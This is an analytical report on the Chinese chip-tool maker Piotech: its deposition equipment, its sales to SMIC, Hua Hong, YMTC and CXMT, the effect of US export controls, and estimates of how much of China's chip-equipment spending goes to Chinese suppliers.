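# Piotech's sales to SMIC, Hua Hong, YMTC and CXMT, and the shift to Chinese-made tools in Chinese chip factories

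## Deposition tools, Piotech and how a fab approves a supplier

Piotech Inc., based in Shenyang, China, makes machines for deposition, the process of laying thin films of material on silicon wafers. It files its accounts under its Chinese name, 拓荆科技, has traded on Shanghai's STAR Market since April 2022, and had revenue of 6.5 billion yuan in 2025. Its customers are fabs, the factories that make chips on those wafers. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes logic chips, which do computation, to other companies' designs. Hua Hong is also a contract chipmaker and mostly uses older processes to make power chips, microcontrollers and similar parts. YMTC makes 3D NAND, storage memory built in stacked layers, and CXMT makes DRAM, the fast working memory of computers. A July 2021 report in the China Securities Journal, *半导体设备商拓荆科技冲刺科创板* (杨 and 彭, 2021), named SMIC, Hua Hong and YMTC as Piotech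 customers.

### What the tools do

A chip is a stack of patterned films. The fab deposits a film over the whole wafer, prints a pattern on it with light, etches away what the pattern leaves exposed, and then repeats these steps. Some films conduct electricity, many insulate, and others serve only as temporary masks for the next etch.

Piotech's tools all use chemical vapour deposition (CVD), in which gases react at the wafer's surface and leave a solid film. Its main product is the plasma-enhanced version, PECVD. The tool brings the wafer to a set temperature, uses radio-frequency power to turn the gas above it into a plasma, and lets the energised gases react. The film grows fast, and because the plasma supplies much of the energy, the wafer can stay fairly cool, which protects the circuits already on it.

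Atomic layer deposition (ALD) is slow but controls film thickness precisely. One gas enters and sticks to the surface in a single layer, the tool flushes out the excess, a second gas reacts with that layer, and the cycle repeats until the film is thick enough. Because each cycle stops by itself once the surface is full, the film is almost equally thick at the top and bottom of a deep hole. Piotech sells a plasma version for silicon-based insulators and a hotter, purely thermal version for metals and metal compounds such as titanium nitride.

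The remaining tools fill gaps. A fab cuts trenches between transistors and has to pack them with insulator, and the job gets harder as the trench gets deeper relative to its width. Film builds up fastest at the mouth, so a narrow trench tends to close at the top with a void still inside. In its share-issue prospectus of April 2026, 拓荆科技's *2025年度向特定对象发行A股股票募集说明书* (2026), the company sorts its gap-filling tools by that ratio:

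- HDPCVD (high-density plasma CVD) is for depth-to-width ratios under 5:1. It deposits film and bombards it with ions at the same time, which knocks material off the mouth and helps to keep it open.
- SACVD (sub-atmospheric CVD) is for ratios under 7:1. It runs at 400 to 550°C and at 30 to 600 torr, where normal air pressure is 760.
- Flowable CVD is for ratios over 7:1. Its film goes on in a fluid state and runs down into the trench, and the fab then hardens it by curing and oxidation.

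These figures describe the work Piotech sells each tool for. They aren't physical limits, and another maker's tool might manage a somewhat deeper trench.

Piotech's range is fairly new. PECVD brought in 97.55% of its main business revenue in 2020, and 杨 and 彭 reported in 2021 that its ALD and SACVD tools were still being tested on customers' lines. By April 2026 the company said its ALD tools were in volume production and all three types of gap-filling tool were in commercial use on several lines. It had shipped more than 3,400 reaction chambers, the sealed vessels in which the film forms, to about 100 production lines. Its most common model has up to three chambers and processes six wafers at once. Piotech also sells machines that bond wafers together. According to figures from SEMI, the industry association, that Piotech cites in the same prospectus, PECVD accounts for about 33% of the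 deposition equipment market, ALD for 11%, and the category that includes the gap-filling tools for 6%. Piotech therefore competes in about half of the market at most. The rest includes metal sputtering and batch furnaces.

### Why newer chips need more films

In 拓荆科技's *2025年度向特定对象发行A股股票发行方案论证分析报告* (2025), a September paper supporting the share issue, the company argued that more complex chip structures need more kinds of film and more deposition steps. The company had an interest in making this argument because it was raising money to build more deposition tools, but the mechanics of chipmaking support the claim.

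3D NAND chips require many deposited films. The fab first deposits alternating films of silicon oxide and silicon nitride, two for every layer of memory cells, so a chip with 200 layers starts from roughly 400 films. One tool can deposit many of them in sequence. The fab then etches narrow holes through the whole stack, which requires a tough carbon mask on top (another deposited film), and coats the inside of each hole with several more films. A stack that thick can bend the wafer, and Piotech sells a PECVD model that coats the back of the wafer to flatten it.

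In DRAM, each memory cell stores its charge in a capacitor that has grown taller and thinner as cells have shrunk. The capacitor's walls need an even coating from top to bottom, which is applied by ALD. Advanced logic chips need insulating films between their many levels of wiring, and extra films for patterning. Chinese fabs cannot buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest lines in one pass, so they print in several passes, usually with deposited films as spacers to set the width of the lines. A fab with less advanced lithography therefore needs more deposition and etching to make the same chip.

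Foreign companies have long supplied most of this equipment. Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan together held about 70% of the world CVD market, according to historical Gartner figures that Piotech quotes without giving a year. That share indicates where Chinese fabs started from but is a poor guide to what they bought last year.

### From prototype to revenue

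A fab runs a new kind of deposition tool on its own line before deciding whether to use it in production, a process called qualification. The clearest account of how a Piotech tool qualifies is in 天健会计师事务所's *关于拓荆科技股份有限公司向特定对象发行股票审核问询函中有关财务事项的说明* (2025), a December 2025 letter in which Piotech's auditor answered questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange.

Development begins with a concept and feasibility stage, in which Piotech works out what customers need and settles the technical plan. In the Alpha stage, its engineers complete the detailed design, build a prototype and test it in-house, partly under particular customers' process conditions. Piotech considers that no major technical obstacle normally remains after Alpha, and since 2025 it has recorded qualifying development costs incurred after that stage as an asset.

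In Beta, the tool goes onto a production line at the customer's fab, where Piotech and the customer adjust it to the fab's process and test whether it stays stable when run in volume. Only a tool that passes enters Gamma, which is volume production. Some customers insist on testing a machine before they commit to buying it, so Piotech supplies them with a "Demo" tool, usually the first unit of a new model or process. If the tool passes, the customer buys it.

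The process is shorter for an ordinary order. Piotech signs a contract, builds the tool to the customer's specification, ships it, then installs and adjusts it on the line. The fab runs its tests and signs the acceptance. Only then does Piotech record revenue, although customers pay part of the price in advance.

In its listing prospectus, 拓荆科技 (2022) said a first order or a new process took 6 to 24 months or more from early talks to acceptance. Even a repeat order took 3 to 24 months from shipment to acceptance. The company attributed the wide range to the state of the customer's production line, changes in the customer's requirements and its sign-off procedures, among other things. The auditor's letter gives the same 3-to-24-month range across all tools, with an average of about one year.

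Some tools take even longer to be accepted. At the end of September 2025, Piotech had shipped goods worth 4.68 billion yuan at cost that customers had not yet accepted. About 13% of that had been out for more than two years. The share of all tools that take this long is probably smaller, because slow cases stay in the unaccepted stock longer and so make up more of it.

Fabs take longer to approve deposition tools than most other tools because the film stays in the chip, as Piotech (拓荆科技) explained in 2022. The film has to work for as long as the chip does, whereas an etching tool leaves only a shape. The fab can measure thickness, evenness, stress and stray particles soon after the film goes on, but it also has to finish the wafer, package the chips and test their reliability and lifetime. A wafer can take two or three months to pass through a modern fab, so each correction to the film may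 add another few months.

Piotech's deposition tools sold for an average of more than 20 million yuan (about 2.8 million US dollars) each between 2022 and September 2025, according to the accounting firm Pan-China (天健会计师事务所). The tools in Piotech's order book at the end of that period also averaged more than 20 million yuan each.

### Why a fab keeps the tool it has

A fab with a working foreign PECVD tool would have to save a great deal of money to justify replacing it with a Piotech tool of the same nominal performance. Two makers' chambers never behave quite alike, so the fab would need to write a new recipe (the exact settings for gas flow, pressure, temperature, power and time). The etching and polishing steps that follow were tuned to the old film and may need retuning. Every trial uses up wafers that the fab could have sold. If a small flaw slips through, later steps can magnify it,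 and the fab discovers the problem weeks afterwards, when the number of working chips drops.

Factory layout has the same effect. Fabs plan a whole line years ahead, fixing the process and the position of each tool, and the auditor 天健会计师事务所 writes in its letter that they rarely change the plan afterwards because of the time and money it would take. The auditor therefore argues that tools Piotech has shipped are very likely to end in a sale. That seems broadly right, though the letter records exceptions. A few finished tools lost their buyer when a customer changed its line or capacity plans, and a very few customers could not complete orders because of what the auditor calls changes in the geopolitical and trade environment.

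Testing does not always follow this order. In 2024 and 2025, Piotech shipped new tools in bulk before small-batch testing was complete, because certain customers needed them urgently and accepted the risk. Piotech did the remaining work on the customers' lines at its own expense.

This caution protects suppliers whose tools are already installed. For years those were American and Japanese companies, but it also protects Piotech once its tools are on the line. It also means that Piotech's revenue lags fabs' decisions to buy. If a fab orders a familiar Piotech tool in June 2024 and receives it that December, at the average pace it signs the acceptance in December 2025, and Piotech records the sale eighteen months after the order. For a new type of tool, the gap between the fab's decision to try it and the recorded sale is even longer. A jump in Piotech's revenue therefore mostly reflects choices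 fabs made a year or two earlier.

### How the Entity List reaches a working fab

Doubt about whether the old supplier will be allowed to keep supplying can break the habit. Once a fab is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, anyone who wants to send it goods, software or technical information covered by US export rules must first apply for a licence. For many listed organisations, officials start by presuming they will refuse. Some entries restrict only certain items.

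The rules also apply outside the United States. US-made goods stay covered wherever they are, so a Lam Research tool in a Singapore warehouse still needs a licence to go to a listed fab. Goods made elsewhere are covered if controlled American content exceeds a set share of their value, generally 25% for China. Under the foreign direct product rules, Commerce can also cover goods with no American parts if their makers used specified US technology, software or equipment. It has exempted some allied countries, including Japan, from parts of these rules.

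After a listing, a fab can keep using the tools it already owns, but parts inside the deposition chambers wear out. Heaters, seals and the perforated plates that spread the gas need regular replacement, and each replacement part is a new export that may need its own licence. Software updates and any technical data needed for a repair may also need licences.

The Entity List governs items rather than people, so it doesn't directly cover service engineers, but an engineer without parts, software or manuals can't do much. A separate US rule, in force since October 2022, bars American citizens, residents and companies from supporting certain advanced chip production in China without a licence, even when no American item is supplied.

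If Commerce lists a Chinese toolmaker, its imported components need licences too. A fab's foreign tools may run for months on stored spare parts, but testing a domestic replacement it has never used could take a year or more, so the fab needs to start testing before the parts run out.

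## 2019 to 2025: US restrictions and the fabs' turn to Piotech

The US government tightened its controls on Chinese chipmaking in steps. It first restricted Huawei, a telecoms company that designs its own chips, then individual fabs, then every Chinese fab above a certain technical level, and in December 2024 Piotech itself. Over roughly the same years, Piotech's revenue rose from 436 million yuan in 2020 to 6.52 billion in 2025. The controls probably caused part of this growth, but Piotech was already selling to SMIC years before SMIC lost access to any supplier.

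### Which fabs lost what

Chinese chipmakers got an early warning in October 2018, when the US Commerce Department put Fujian Jinhua, a company building a DRAM fab, on the Entity List. American toolmakers pulled out their engineers, and the project stalled.

The US Commerce Department added Huawei to its Entity List in May 2019. Other companies made Huawei's chips, so at first it lost American chips and design software. The restrictions began to affect the fabs in May 2020, when Commerce extended its rules to chips made abroad to Huawei's designs on American equipment. In August it extended them to nearly any chip sold to Huawei. Advanced fabs everywhere used American tools, so TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, stopped supplying Huawei that September, and SMIC also needed a licence to serve it.

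The US added SMIC to its Entity List in December 2020. Officials would by default refuse licences only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at the 10-nanometre generation or below, and would judge all other applications case by case. SMIC's most advanced production line was then at 14 nanometres. Few deposition tools serve only one generation of chip, so SMIC could still hope to get most of them, but its suppliers had to apply for a licence each time.

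The rules of 7 October 2022 applied to kinds of fab, whether or not Commerce had listed the owner. They covered plants in China that make any of the following:

- logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with the fin-shaped transistors typical of those generations
- 3D NAND with 128 layers or more
- DRAM with a half-pitch (half the spacing between repeated lines) of 18 nanometres or less

Suppliers needed a licence to provide anything covered by US export rules, including spare parts, if they knew it was for an advanced chip plant in China. Officials would normally refuse the licence if the plant was Chinese-owned. In practice, the rule covered SMIC's most advanced lines and the production of YMTC's current products and CXMT's newest DRAM. Hua Hong was least affected because it used older processes. In December 2022, the US Commerce Department also put YMTC on the Entity List, which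 extended the licence requirement from its advanced production to the whole company.

Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own export controls in 2023, closing part of the gap left by the US rules. From July, Japan required export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, several of them for deposition. From September, the Dutch government required them for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines and for some ALD tools, of which the Dutch company ASM International is a leading supplier. Neither government named China or any fab in its rules, which applied to types of machine. Chinese fabs could therefore still buy Japanese and Dutch tools below the thresholds.

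On 2 December 2024 the US Commerce Department added 140 organisations to the Entity List, including Piotech and Naura, a larger Chinese toolmaker. Most of the 140 were Chinese toolmakers and their affiliates. The same package put controls on two dozen more types of equipment and replaced the 18-nanometre test for DRAM with measures of cell size and density.

Commerce left CXMT off the list that day and had not added it by the end of 2025. The US Defense Department named CXMT as a Chinese military company in January 2025, but that designation concerns defence contracts and doesn't stop toolmakers from selling to it. CXMT has had more room than SMIC or YMTC to keep buying abroad because the licence requirement covers only its advanced lines.

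### Piotech's own supply of parts

The October 2022 rules also required licences for US-controlled parts that a Chinese company would build into chipmaking tools, so they affected Piotech two years before the US put the company itself on the Entity List. Piotech's stock of parts and materials rose from 819 million yuan at the end of 2022 to 2.17 billion a year later. Its auditor, Pan-China, attributes the increase to growing orders, longer waits for some imported parts and the international situation. With this stockpile to pay for, Piotech's operations used 1.66 billion yuan of cash in 2023, and its borrowing rose from 670 million yuan at the end of 2022 to 3.64 billion at the end of 2024.

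Piotech also invested in its suppliers. In 2024 it took small stakes in two Chinese companies that sell it ceramic heaters and the plates that spread gas in the chamber. From December 2024, a fund it had helped set up invested in makers of seals, heating belts, gas-flow meters and valves, according to Piotech's April 2026 prospectus. Fabs on the US Entity List struggle to replace similar parts in their foreign tools.

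The Entity listing had no obvious effect on Piotech's business in 2025. Revenue grew faster than in 2024, and the auditor reports that Piotech went back to routine purchasing as it found more sources of supply. Piotech doesn't mention the listing in the risk section of the 2026 prospectus. But it still held 2.62 billion yuan of parts and materials in September 2025, so a shortage of particular American or Japanese components could take a long time to affect sales.

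### Who the customers are

The evidence for named customers dates back to July 2021, when 杨 and 彭, drawing on Piotech's disclosures for its stock-market listing, named six companies with Piotech tools on their production lines: SMIC, Hua Hong, YMTC, CXMT, the Xiamen fab 厦门联芯 and the Beijing chipmaker 燕东微电子. The evidence for CXMT is as good as that for the other three large fabs, since all four appear in the same list.

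SMIC is the only one of these chipmakers with a documented history as a Piotech customer. Piotech sent it a first 12-inch PECVD tool for testing in 2011, and the tool passed on the production line in 2013. In 2014 SMIC placed its first order for a volume-production model. For the others, the only record is a statement that Piotech's tools were in use. That could mean dozens of machines or a single one on trial, since Piotech had shipped only a little over 150 tools in total.

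Piotech has disclosed much less since then. In the December 2025 letter, the auditor describes the main customers as well-known companies with a dominant position in the chip supply chain, but names none of them when it discusses sales. It also withholds the revenue and margin of Piotech's new products, marking the figures as exempt from disclosure. In the risk section of the 2026 prospectus, Piotech doesn't name its customers or give the largest customers' share of sales. It has an obvious reason to be discreet, since knowing which fabs buy which advanced tools would help US officials, though Piotech doesn't give this reason itself.

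Even so, sales are probably concentrated. Few Chinese companies run large fabs, and the auditor attributes a fall in Piotech's overall margin to shipments to certain customers. Small customers could hardly have had that effect. Some buyers also have ties to Piotech, which warns in its prospectus that sales to "related-party" customers may rise as it expands. It is reasonable to think that SMIC, YMTC, CXMT and Hua Hong are still customers, and even the main ones, but these filings don't show how much any of them bought in 2024 or 2025.

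### The growth in sales and orders

Piotech's revenue was 71 million yuan in 2018, 251 million in 2019 and 436 million in 2020. 拓荆科技 (2022) reported 758 million for 2021 in its listing notice. The figures from 2022 on come from the auditor's letter, except the full-year 2025 figures, which come from the 2026 prospectus. Amounts are in billions of yuan.

| | Revenue | Gross margin | Order backlog at end of period | Shipped but not accepted, at cost | Part of that over two years old |
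|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.71 | 44.3% | 5.14 | 1.31 | 8% |
| 2023 | 2.70 | 47.1% | 6.88 | 1.93 | 9% |
| 2024 | 4.10 | 41.7% | 9.26 | 4.16 | 9% |
| January to September 2025 | 4.22 | 33.3% | 10.71 | 4.68 | 13% |
| Whole of 2025 | 6.52 | 34.0% (equipment only) | – | 4.36 (after write-downs) | – |

Revenue trails the fabs' decisions by a year or more, so new orders better show when the fabs turned to Piotech. The company doesn't report new orders in these documents, but adding equipment revenue to the change in backlog gives an estimate of about 4.4 billion yuan in 2023, 6.3 billion in 2024 and 5.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025. This assumes that few orders were cancelled and that Piotech values backlog and revenue on the same basis. If so, orders grew by around 45% in 2024 and more slowly in 2025.

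Revenue had already jumped by 125% in 2022. With a lag of about a year, most of those sales resulted from decisions made in 2021 or early 2022, after SMIC's listing and before the October 2022 rules.

### The hurried shipments of 2024 and 2025

Production figures roughly indicate the scale on which Piotech shipped new tools to customers with urgent needs before finishing small-batch testing. Piotech ran its factories at 71% of rated capacity in 2023 and 137% in 2024. In 2024 it sold only 55% as many tools as it built, and the value of machines awaiting acceptance more than doubled. Much of that year's output was therefore still unproven in customers' fabs at the end of the year.

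Getting the tools to work used up a lot of extra parts, and Piotech recorded the cost of those parts when customers accepted the tools. Gross margin fell to 19.9% in the first quarter of 2025, then recovered, bringing the figure for the first nine months to 33.3%. Four other Chinese toolmakers that the auditor, Pan-China, uses for comparison kept margins between 39% and 50% over the same nine months, so this wasn't a bad year for the industry in general. Customers accepted tools in quantity, and revenue in the last quarter of 2025 alone was about 2.3 billion yuan, more than in all of 2022. But among machines awaiting acceptance, the share that had been out for over two years also rose, from 9% to 13%, which the auditor links to the longer testing that new products need.

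The auditor names three of the products behind the 2025 jump in revenue: a PECVD tool for the oxide-nitride stacks used in 3D NAND, a tool that deposits carbon masks, and the HDPCVD gap-filling tool. YMTC is the most likely buyer of the 3D NAND tool, because it is China's main 3D NAND maker and had good reason to hurry, having been on the Entity List since December 2022. This is a guess based on the product, though, and foreign companies also make 3D NAND in China. Logic and DRAM fabs use carbon masks and gap-filling films too, so the urgent customers may have included SMIC or CXMT.

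Piotech also lost some sales because of trade restrictions, though apparently not many. The restrictions kept a very few customers from completing their orders, and Piotech wrote off the full value of those machines. Its write-downs on shipped tools, for all reasons, came to no more than about 35 million yuan in September 2025, so the lost machines still on the books must have cost less than that, which is the price of one or two tools. The auditor doesn't explain how the restrictions stopped the orders. US rules don't forbid a Chinese fab to buy a Chinese tool, so the buyers may have been outside China or unable to get the other machines they needed for the same line.

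### Did the controls cause the shift?

The timing suggests that US restrictions don't fully explain the fabs' turn to Piotech. SMIC began testing Piotech's tools eight years before the US put Huawei on the Entity List. Piotech's revenue more than tripled in 2019, mostly on orders that fabs must have placed before or around that listing. By mid-2021 Piotech had tools in the fabs of all four big Chinese chipmakers, and of the four, only SMIC was then on the Entity List. The fabs' fear of losing suppliers may have started with Fujian Jinhua's listing in 2018, but it can't explain the years of work before that.

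State money explains much of that early work. The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, the main state fund for the chip industry, was a shareholder by January 2018. It owned 26.5% of Piotech before the stock-market listing and 18.6% at the end of 2025. Piotech has also carried out national research projects with public grants. It needed the support, since it reported a profit of 68 million yuan in 2021 but would have lost 82 million without one-off items. The state fund has also invested in several of the fabs that buy the tools. However, China's industrial policy is hard to separate from the US controls. The State Council's July 2020 support package for the chip industry came two months after the US cut Huawei off from foreign fabs, and was probably partly a response to that.

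Fab expansion accounts for another large share of Piotech's growth. When Chinese fabs build new lines, every supplier sells more. Each of the four other toolmakers in the comparison group grew by between 32% and 52% in both 2023 and 2024. Piotech did better, but not by a wide margin, growing by 59% and 52% in those years. It pulled far ahead only in the first nine months of 2025, when it grew by 85% against 29% to 46% for the others, and that lead came largely from the advanced tools it had shipped in a hurry. Expansion also helps local suppliers indirectly, because a new line has no old recipes to protect and a fab therefore gives up less by choosing an unfamiliar tool.

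Price looks like a weaker explanation. Piotech earned gross margins of 44% to 47% in 2022 and 2023, about the same as its Chinese peers, and a company that won orders by undercutting all its competitors would probably have earned less. It may still have charged less than Applied Materials or Lam, since its costs are probably lower, but the filings contain no foreign prices to compare.

Better tools clearly contributed to Piotech's growth. In 2021 fabs were using its machines for chips at 14 nanometres and above, and tests had started at 10 nanometres and below. The range has widened a great deal since. In the 2022 listing notice, Piotech attributed its growth to improved products and more demand for chip equipment in China. In the 2025 letter, the explanation shifted slightly to better products and Chinese fabs' growing demand for Chinese-made equipment. The US controls also helped Piotech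 improve its products, because deposition tools improve by running on real production lines, and a fab worried about its American supplier is more willing to lend a line.

The hurried shipments are the best evidence that more than ordinary competition drove the fabs' purchases. A fab that is free to buy a proven tool from Lam has little reason to install many machines that haven't passed a small trial. The auditor cites only urgent business needs, which a tight construction schedule could have created without US restrictions. But these tools were for advanced processes, for which the 2022 rules had made American equipment hardest to get. The most likely explanation is that state funding and SMIC's early patience gave Piotech a product, fab expansion gave it a market, and the controls made its customers take the newest and least tested tools years sooner than they otherwise would have.

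## 2025 and 2026: how much equipment spending goes to Chinese suppliers

Chinese suppliers received 21% to 23% of what fabs in China spent on chipmaking equipment in 2025, according to three estimates. For deposition tools, the share was about 27%. The 35% that press reports often give for all equipment is probably a share of the number of machines, which is higher than the share of spending because Chinese machines are cheaper on average.

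### The share by value

*China Semicap*, by Lin, Rasgon and colleagues (2026) for the broker Bernstein, estimated that Chinese suppliers' share of equipment spending rose from 16% in 2024 to 21% in 2025. 周 and 李 (2026), writing for the Chinese broker Dongwu Securities, estimated that the share rose from 13% in 2017 to 20% in 2024 and expected it to reach 22% in 2025. The Chinese semiconductor analysis firm Jiwei gave the highest estimate for 2025, 23% of the money Chinese companies spent on new equipment, according to 이 (2026) in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, an article for the South Korean newspaper ETNews.

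The estimates of the share are close for 2025 but differ on how fast it rose. Bernstein's figures show a rise of five percentage points in one year, while Dongwu's show a rise of about one point a year since 2017.

Part of any jump in the Chinese suppliers' share may come from a drop in foreign purchases. Sales to China by ASML and KLA, an American maker of inspection equipment, grew by 32% and 28% a year respectively from 2018 to 2024, then fell in 2025. Both companies have few Chinese competitors, so Lin and colleagues take the fall as a sign that fabs had bought early. While fabs use up their stockpiles of foreign tools, the Chinese share of spending rises even if no fab has switched suppliers.

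The fabs have also replaced American tools with Japanese ones. Tokyo Electron's sales to China grew by 25% a year from 2018 to 2024, against 15% for Lam Research and 12% for Applied Materials. Lin and colleagues conclude that the fabs cared more about moving away from American suppliers than about buying everything in China. In 2025, however, Lam's China revenue rose by 36%, while Tokyo Electron's fell by 20% and Applied's by 12%. Chinese suppliers also gained share that year. Bernstein says Lam's sales grew because most of the new demand came from advanced logic, where Lam is strong, and because US rules still allow the sale of most dry etching tools.

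### What the 35% counts

Jiwei also reports that Chinese-made tools were 35% of installed tools in 2025, up from 25% a year earlier. 이 describes this as a share of the equipment already in the fabs, which would include tools installed over many years. Wang's *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (2026) could mean either that total or only the year's installations. TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026), a summary of Chinese-language press reports, attributes the same two figures to the China Semiconductor Industry Association without defining them. Jiwei's and TrendForce's figures probably have the same origin, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

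The Chinese share of all installed tools could hardly rise from 25% to 35% in one year. Suppose Chinese fabs had 100 tools at the end of 2024, 25 of them Chinese, and added 20 during 2025 without scrapping any. To reach 35%, they would need 42 Chinese tools, so 17 of the 20 new ones (85%) would have to be Chinese. If they added only 15 tools, they would fall just short even if all 15 were Chinese.

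Jiwei's own figure by value makes this harder to believe. If Chinese suppliers sold 85% of the new machines but received 23% of the money, the average foreign machine cost about nineteen times as much as the average Chinese one. A gap that wide is very unlikely, because Piotech's deposition tools sell for more than 20 million yuan each.

If 35% is instead the Chinese share of the tools that fabs installed during 2025, the average foreign machine cost about 1.8 times as much as the average Chinese one. That is plausible, because lithography machines are mostly foreign and very expensive. The 35% is therefore most likely the share of tools installed in that one year, although ETNews describes it differently.

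| Source | What it measures | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Domestic share by value | 16% | 21% |
| 周 and 李 | Overall domestic share | 20% | 22% (forecast) |
| Jiwei, in 이 | Share of money spent on new tools | – | 23% |
| Jiwei, in 이 | Share of installed tools | 25% | 35% |
| Industry association, in TrendForce | Share of equipment used, undefined | 25% | 35% |

TrendForce also cites domestic shares of over 40% for etching and deposition and 18% for lithography. Such figures mean little without a definition, as the lithography share shows. State-affiliated bodies placed 421 orders for Chinese lithography tools and parts in 2025, worth about 850 million yuan in total, or an average of about 2 million yuan per order. A single advanced lithography machine from ASML costs many tens of millions of dollars.

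### A worked estimate for deposition

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, measures Chinese companies' share of world sales in each class of chipmaking tool. In *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026), Dohmen and Feldgoise use the centre's Supply Chain Explorer database to calculate that this share was 2% for deposition tools in 2019, about 7% in 2024 and 9.8% in 2025. In 2025, Chinese companies also had 10.2% of the market for etching and cleaning tools and 0.2% of the market for lithography tools.

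Chinese toolmakers sell mostly at home, so their world share understates their position in China. A rough conversion for 2025 goes as follows:

- World sales of equipment for processing wafers were about $115.7 billion. (SEMI (2026) reports $135.1 billion for all chip equipment, which includes testing and packaging machines.)
- If deposition tools made up 22% of that, the world deposition market was about $25.5 billion.
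- If China bought 36.5% of them, its share of all equipment, the Chinese deposition market was about $9.3 billion.

Piotech's 2025 revenue was 6.52 billion yuan (about $0.9 billion), roughly a tenth of the Chinese deposition equipment market. All Chinese deposition suppliers together sold about $2.5 billion, or 9.8% of the $25.5 billion global market. If they sold almost nothing abroad, they supplied about 27% of the Chinese market.

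The size of the world market cancels out of the 27%, which is 9.8 divided by 36.5. The result therefore depends heavily on China's share of world spending on deposition equipment, which can change quickly. *China Electronics News* reported in January 2026 that China bought 43% of all chip equipment in the third quarter of 2025. At that rate, the domestic share would be about 23%. Chinese fabs may also spend more of their budgets on deposition than fabs elsewhere, because they print fine patterns in several passes. In that case, both Piotech's share and the total would be lower.

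Bernstein's separate estimate for deposition is also 27%, compared with 31% for dry etching. The agreement on deposition is reassuring, though both estimates probably rely partly on the same companies' accounts. Lin and colleagues find that Naura made 65% of Chinese suppliers' deposition sales in 2025 and AMEC, a Chinese company better known for etching tools, made 3%. That leaves at most 32% for Piotech and all other Chinese suppliers, or about 9% of the Chinese deposition market, which is close to the estimate of a tenth.

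Naura leads partly because it also makes sputtering equipment, which Piotech doesn't. Piotech's tools cover about half of the market, and its share of that half in China was probably around a fifth.

Piotech's revenue grew by 59% in 2025, while deposition sales by Chinese suppliers as a group grew by 67%, so Piotech slightly lost share among them. Lin and colleagues attribute this to delays in recording revenue. Revenue usually lags shipment by about a year, so Piotech's 2025 revenue comes largely from tools it shipped in 2024. The delay probably doesn't distort the total much, though, because the value of its shipped but unaccepted machines was about the same at the end of 2025 as at the start, which means customers accepted roughly as much as it shipped.

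### The unpublished 50% rule

The Chinese government requires chipmakers to use at least 50% Chinese-made equipment when they add capacity, according to Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025). The article, dated 30 December, relies on three unnamed people familiar with the matter. The government hasn't published the rule, and the industry ministry didn't respond to Reuters' questions.

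The sources said officials had explained the rule to chipmakers "in recent months". A company seeking state approval to build or expand a plant has to show through its procurement tenders that at least half of the equipment will be Chinese. Officials usually reject applications that fall short, but they relax the requirement when supply is tight and for advanced production lines, where Chinese suppliers can't yet provide everything. One source said the authorities would prefer much more than 50% and eventually want 100%.

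TrendForce relayed a similar account in January, again from unnamed sources, and may well have drawn on the same reporting. It isn't clear whether the 50% refers to spending or to the number of machines. If it refers to machines, and foreign ones cost 1.8 times as much on average, a fab that barely met the requirement would spend about 36% of its equipment budget on Chinese tools, still well above the 2025 average. The gap isn't surprising, because the rule was new and exempts part of the most expensive capacity.

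Reuters reports that the 50% rule leads fabs to choose Chinese suppliers even where they could still buy American, Japanese, South Korean or European tools. A recent Piotech order for an older production line may therefore result more from Beijing's policy than from Washington's. The rule also seems to help Chinese toolmakers get their machines onto working lines. Two of Reuters' sources said Naura was testing etching tools on SMIC's 7-nanometre line, and one person said the rule had sped up that work.

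### Shares at individual fabs

Of the four large chipmakers, YMTC is the only one for which these reports give the Chinese share of a whole fab's equipment. Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50% local tooling threshold* cites three people interviewed by Reuters, who said that more than half of the fab's equipment is Chinese. Reuters reported in April 2026 that the fab was due to start operating late in the year and reach 50,000 wafers a month in 2027. YMTC's two older fabs can make 200,000 wafers a month together, so the new one will add only a quarter to the company's capacity.

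YMTC wants Chinese suppliers to provide at least 60%, and perhaps 70%, of the tools for its fourth fab, according to a November Reuters report relayed by Jornal 24 Horas in *YMTC planeja usar até 70% de equipamentos chineses em nova fábrica* (2026). The fab is meant to make YMTC's most advanced chips, which have more than 300 layers. Construction should begin in 2027, and YMTC had not yet placed formal orders, so the target could slip. YMTC's advanced production still depends on foreign equipment, according to Li (2026) in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*.

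According to Chinese-language press reports summarized by TrendForce in January 2026, Piotech's share of the PECVD equipment on YMTC's 3D NAND lines had doubled from 15% to 30%. This claim is second-hand, but it is much more specific about a named customer than anything in Piotech's recent filings. It fits with Piotech's 2025 sales of tools for 3D NAND films. It would also make sense for Piotech's share to be higher at YMTC, which is on the Entity List, than its average across China.

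TrendForce reports that Naura supplied more than 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines. For Hua Hong, it mentions only an order for cleaning tools from ACM Research, another supplier of Chinese-made equipment. These reports don't include the overall share of equipment spending that goes to Chinese suppliers at either company, and they contain no figures for CXMT. Fabs' tender results and CXMT's stock-market listing documents would be better evidence than press summaries.

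### Piotech and its competitors in 2026

Piotech's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 5.22 billion yuan, up 24% on a year earlier. Net profit more than quadrupled to 2.43 billion yuan, but it is a poor measure of Piotech's tool sales because it included a 1.64-billion-yuan rise in the value of the company's financial investments, as 陈 (2026) reported in *公允价值变动收益16.37亿元，拓荆科技前三季度归母净利24.31亿元，同比增336.79%*. Without one-off items, profit was 929 million yuan, about double the 2025 figure.

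The rise in gross margin from 33.3% to 41.7% is better evidence of progress. Piotech attributes it to larger-scale production and to newer products for advanced memory and logic, including tools for 3D NAND film stacks and gap filling. Some of these are the types of tool that Piotech shipped in a hurry in 2024 and 2025, and it now seems to be earning normal margins on them.

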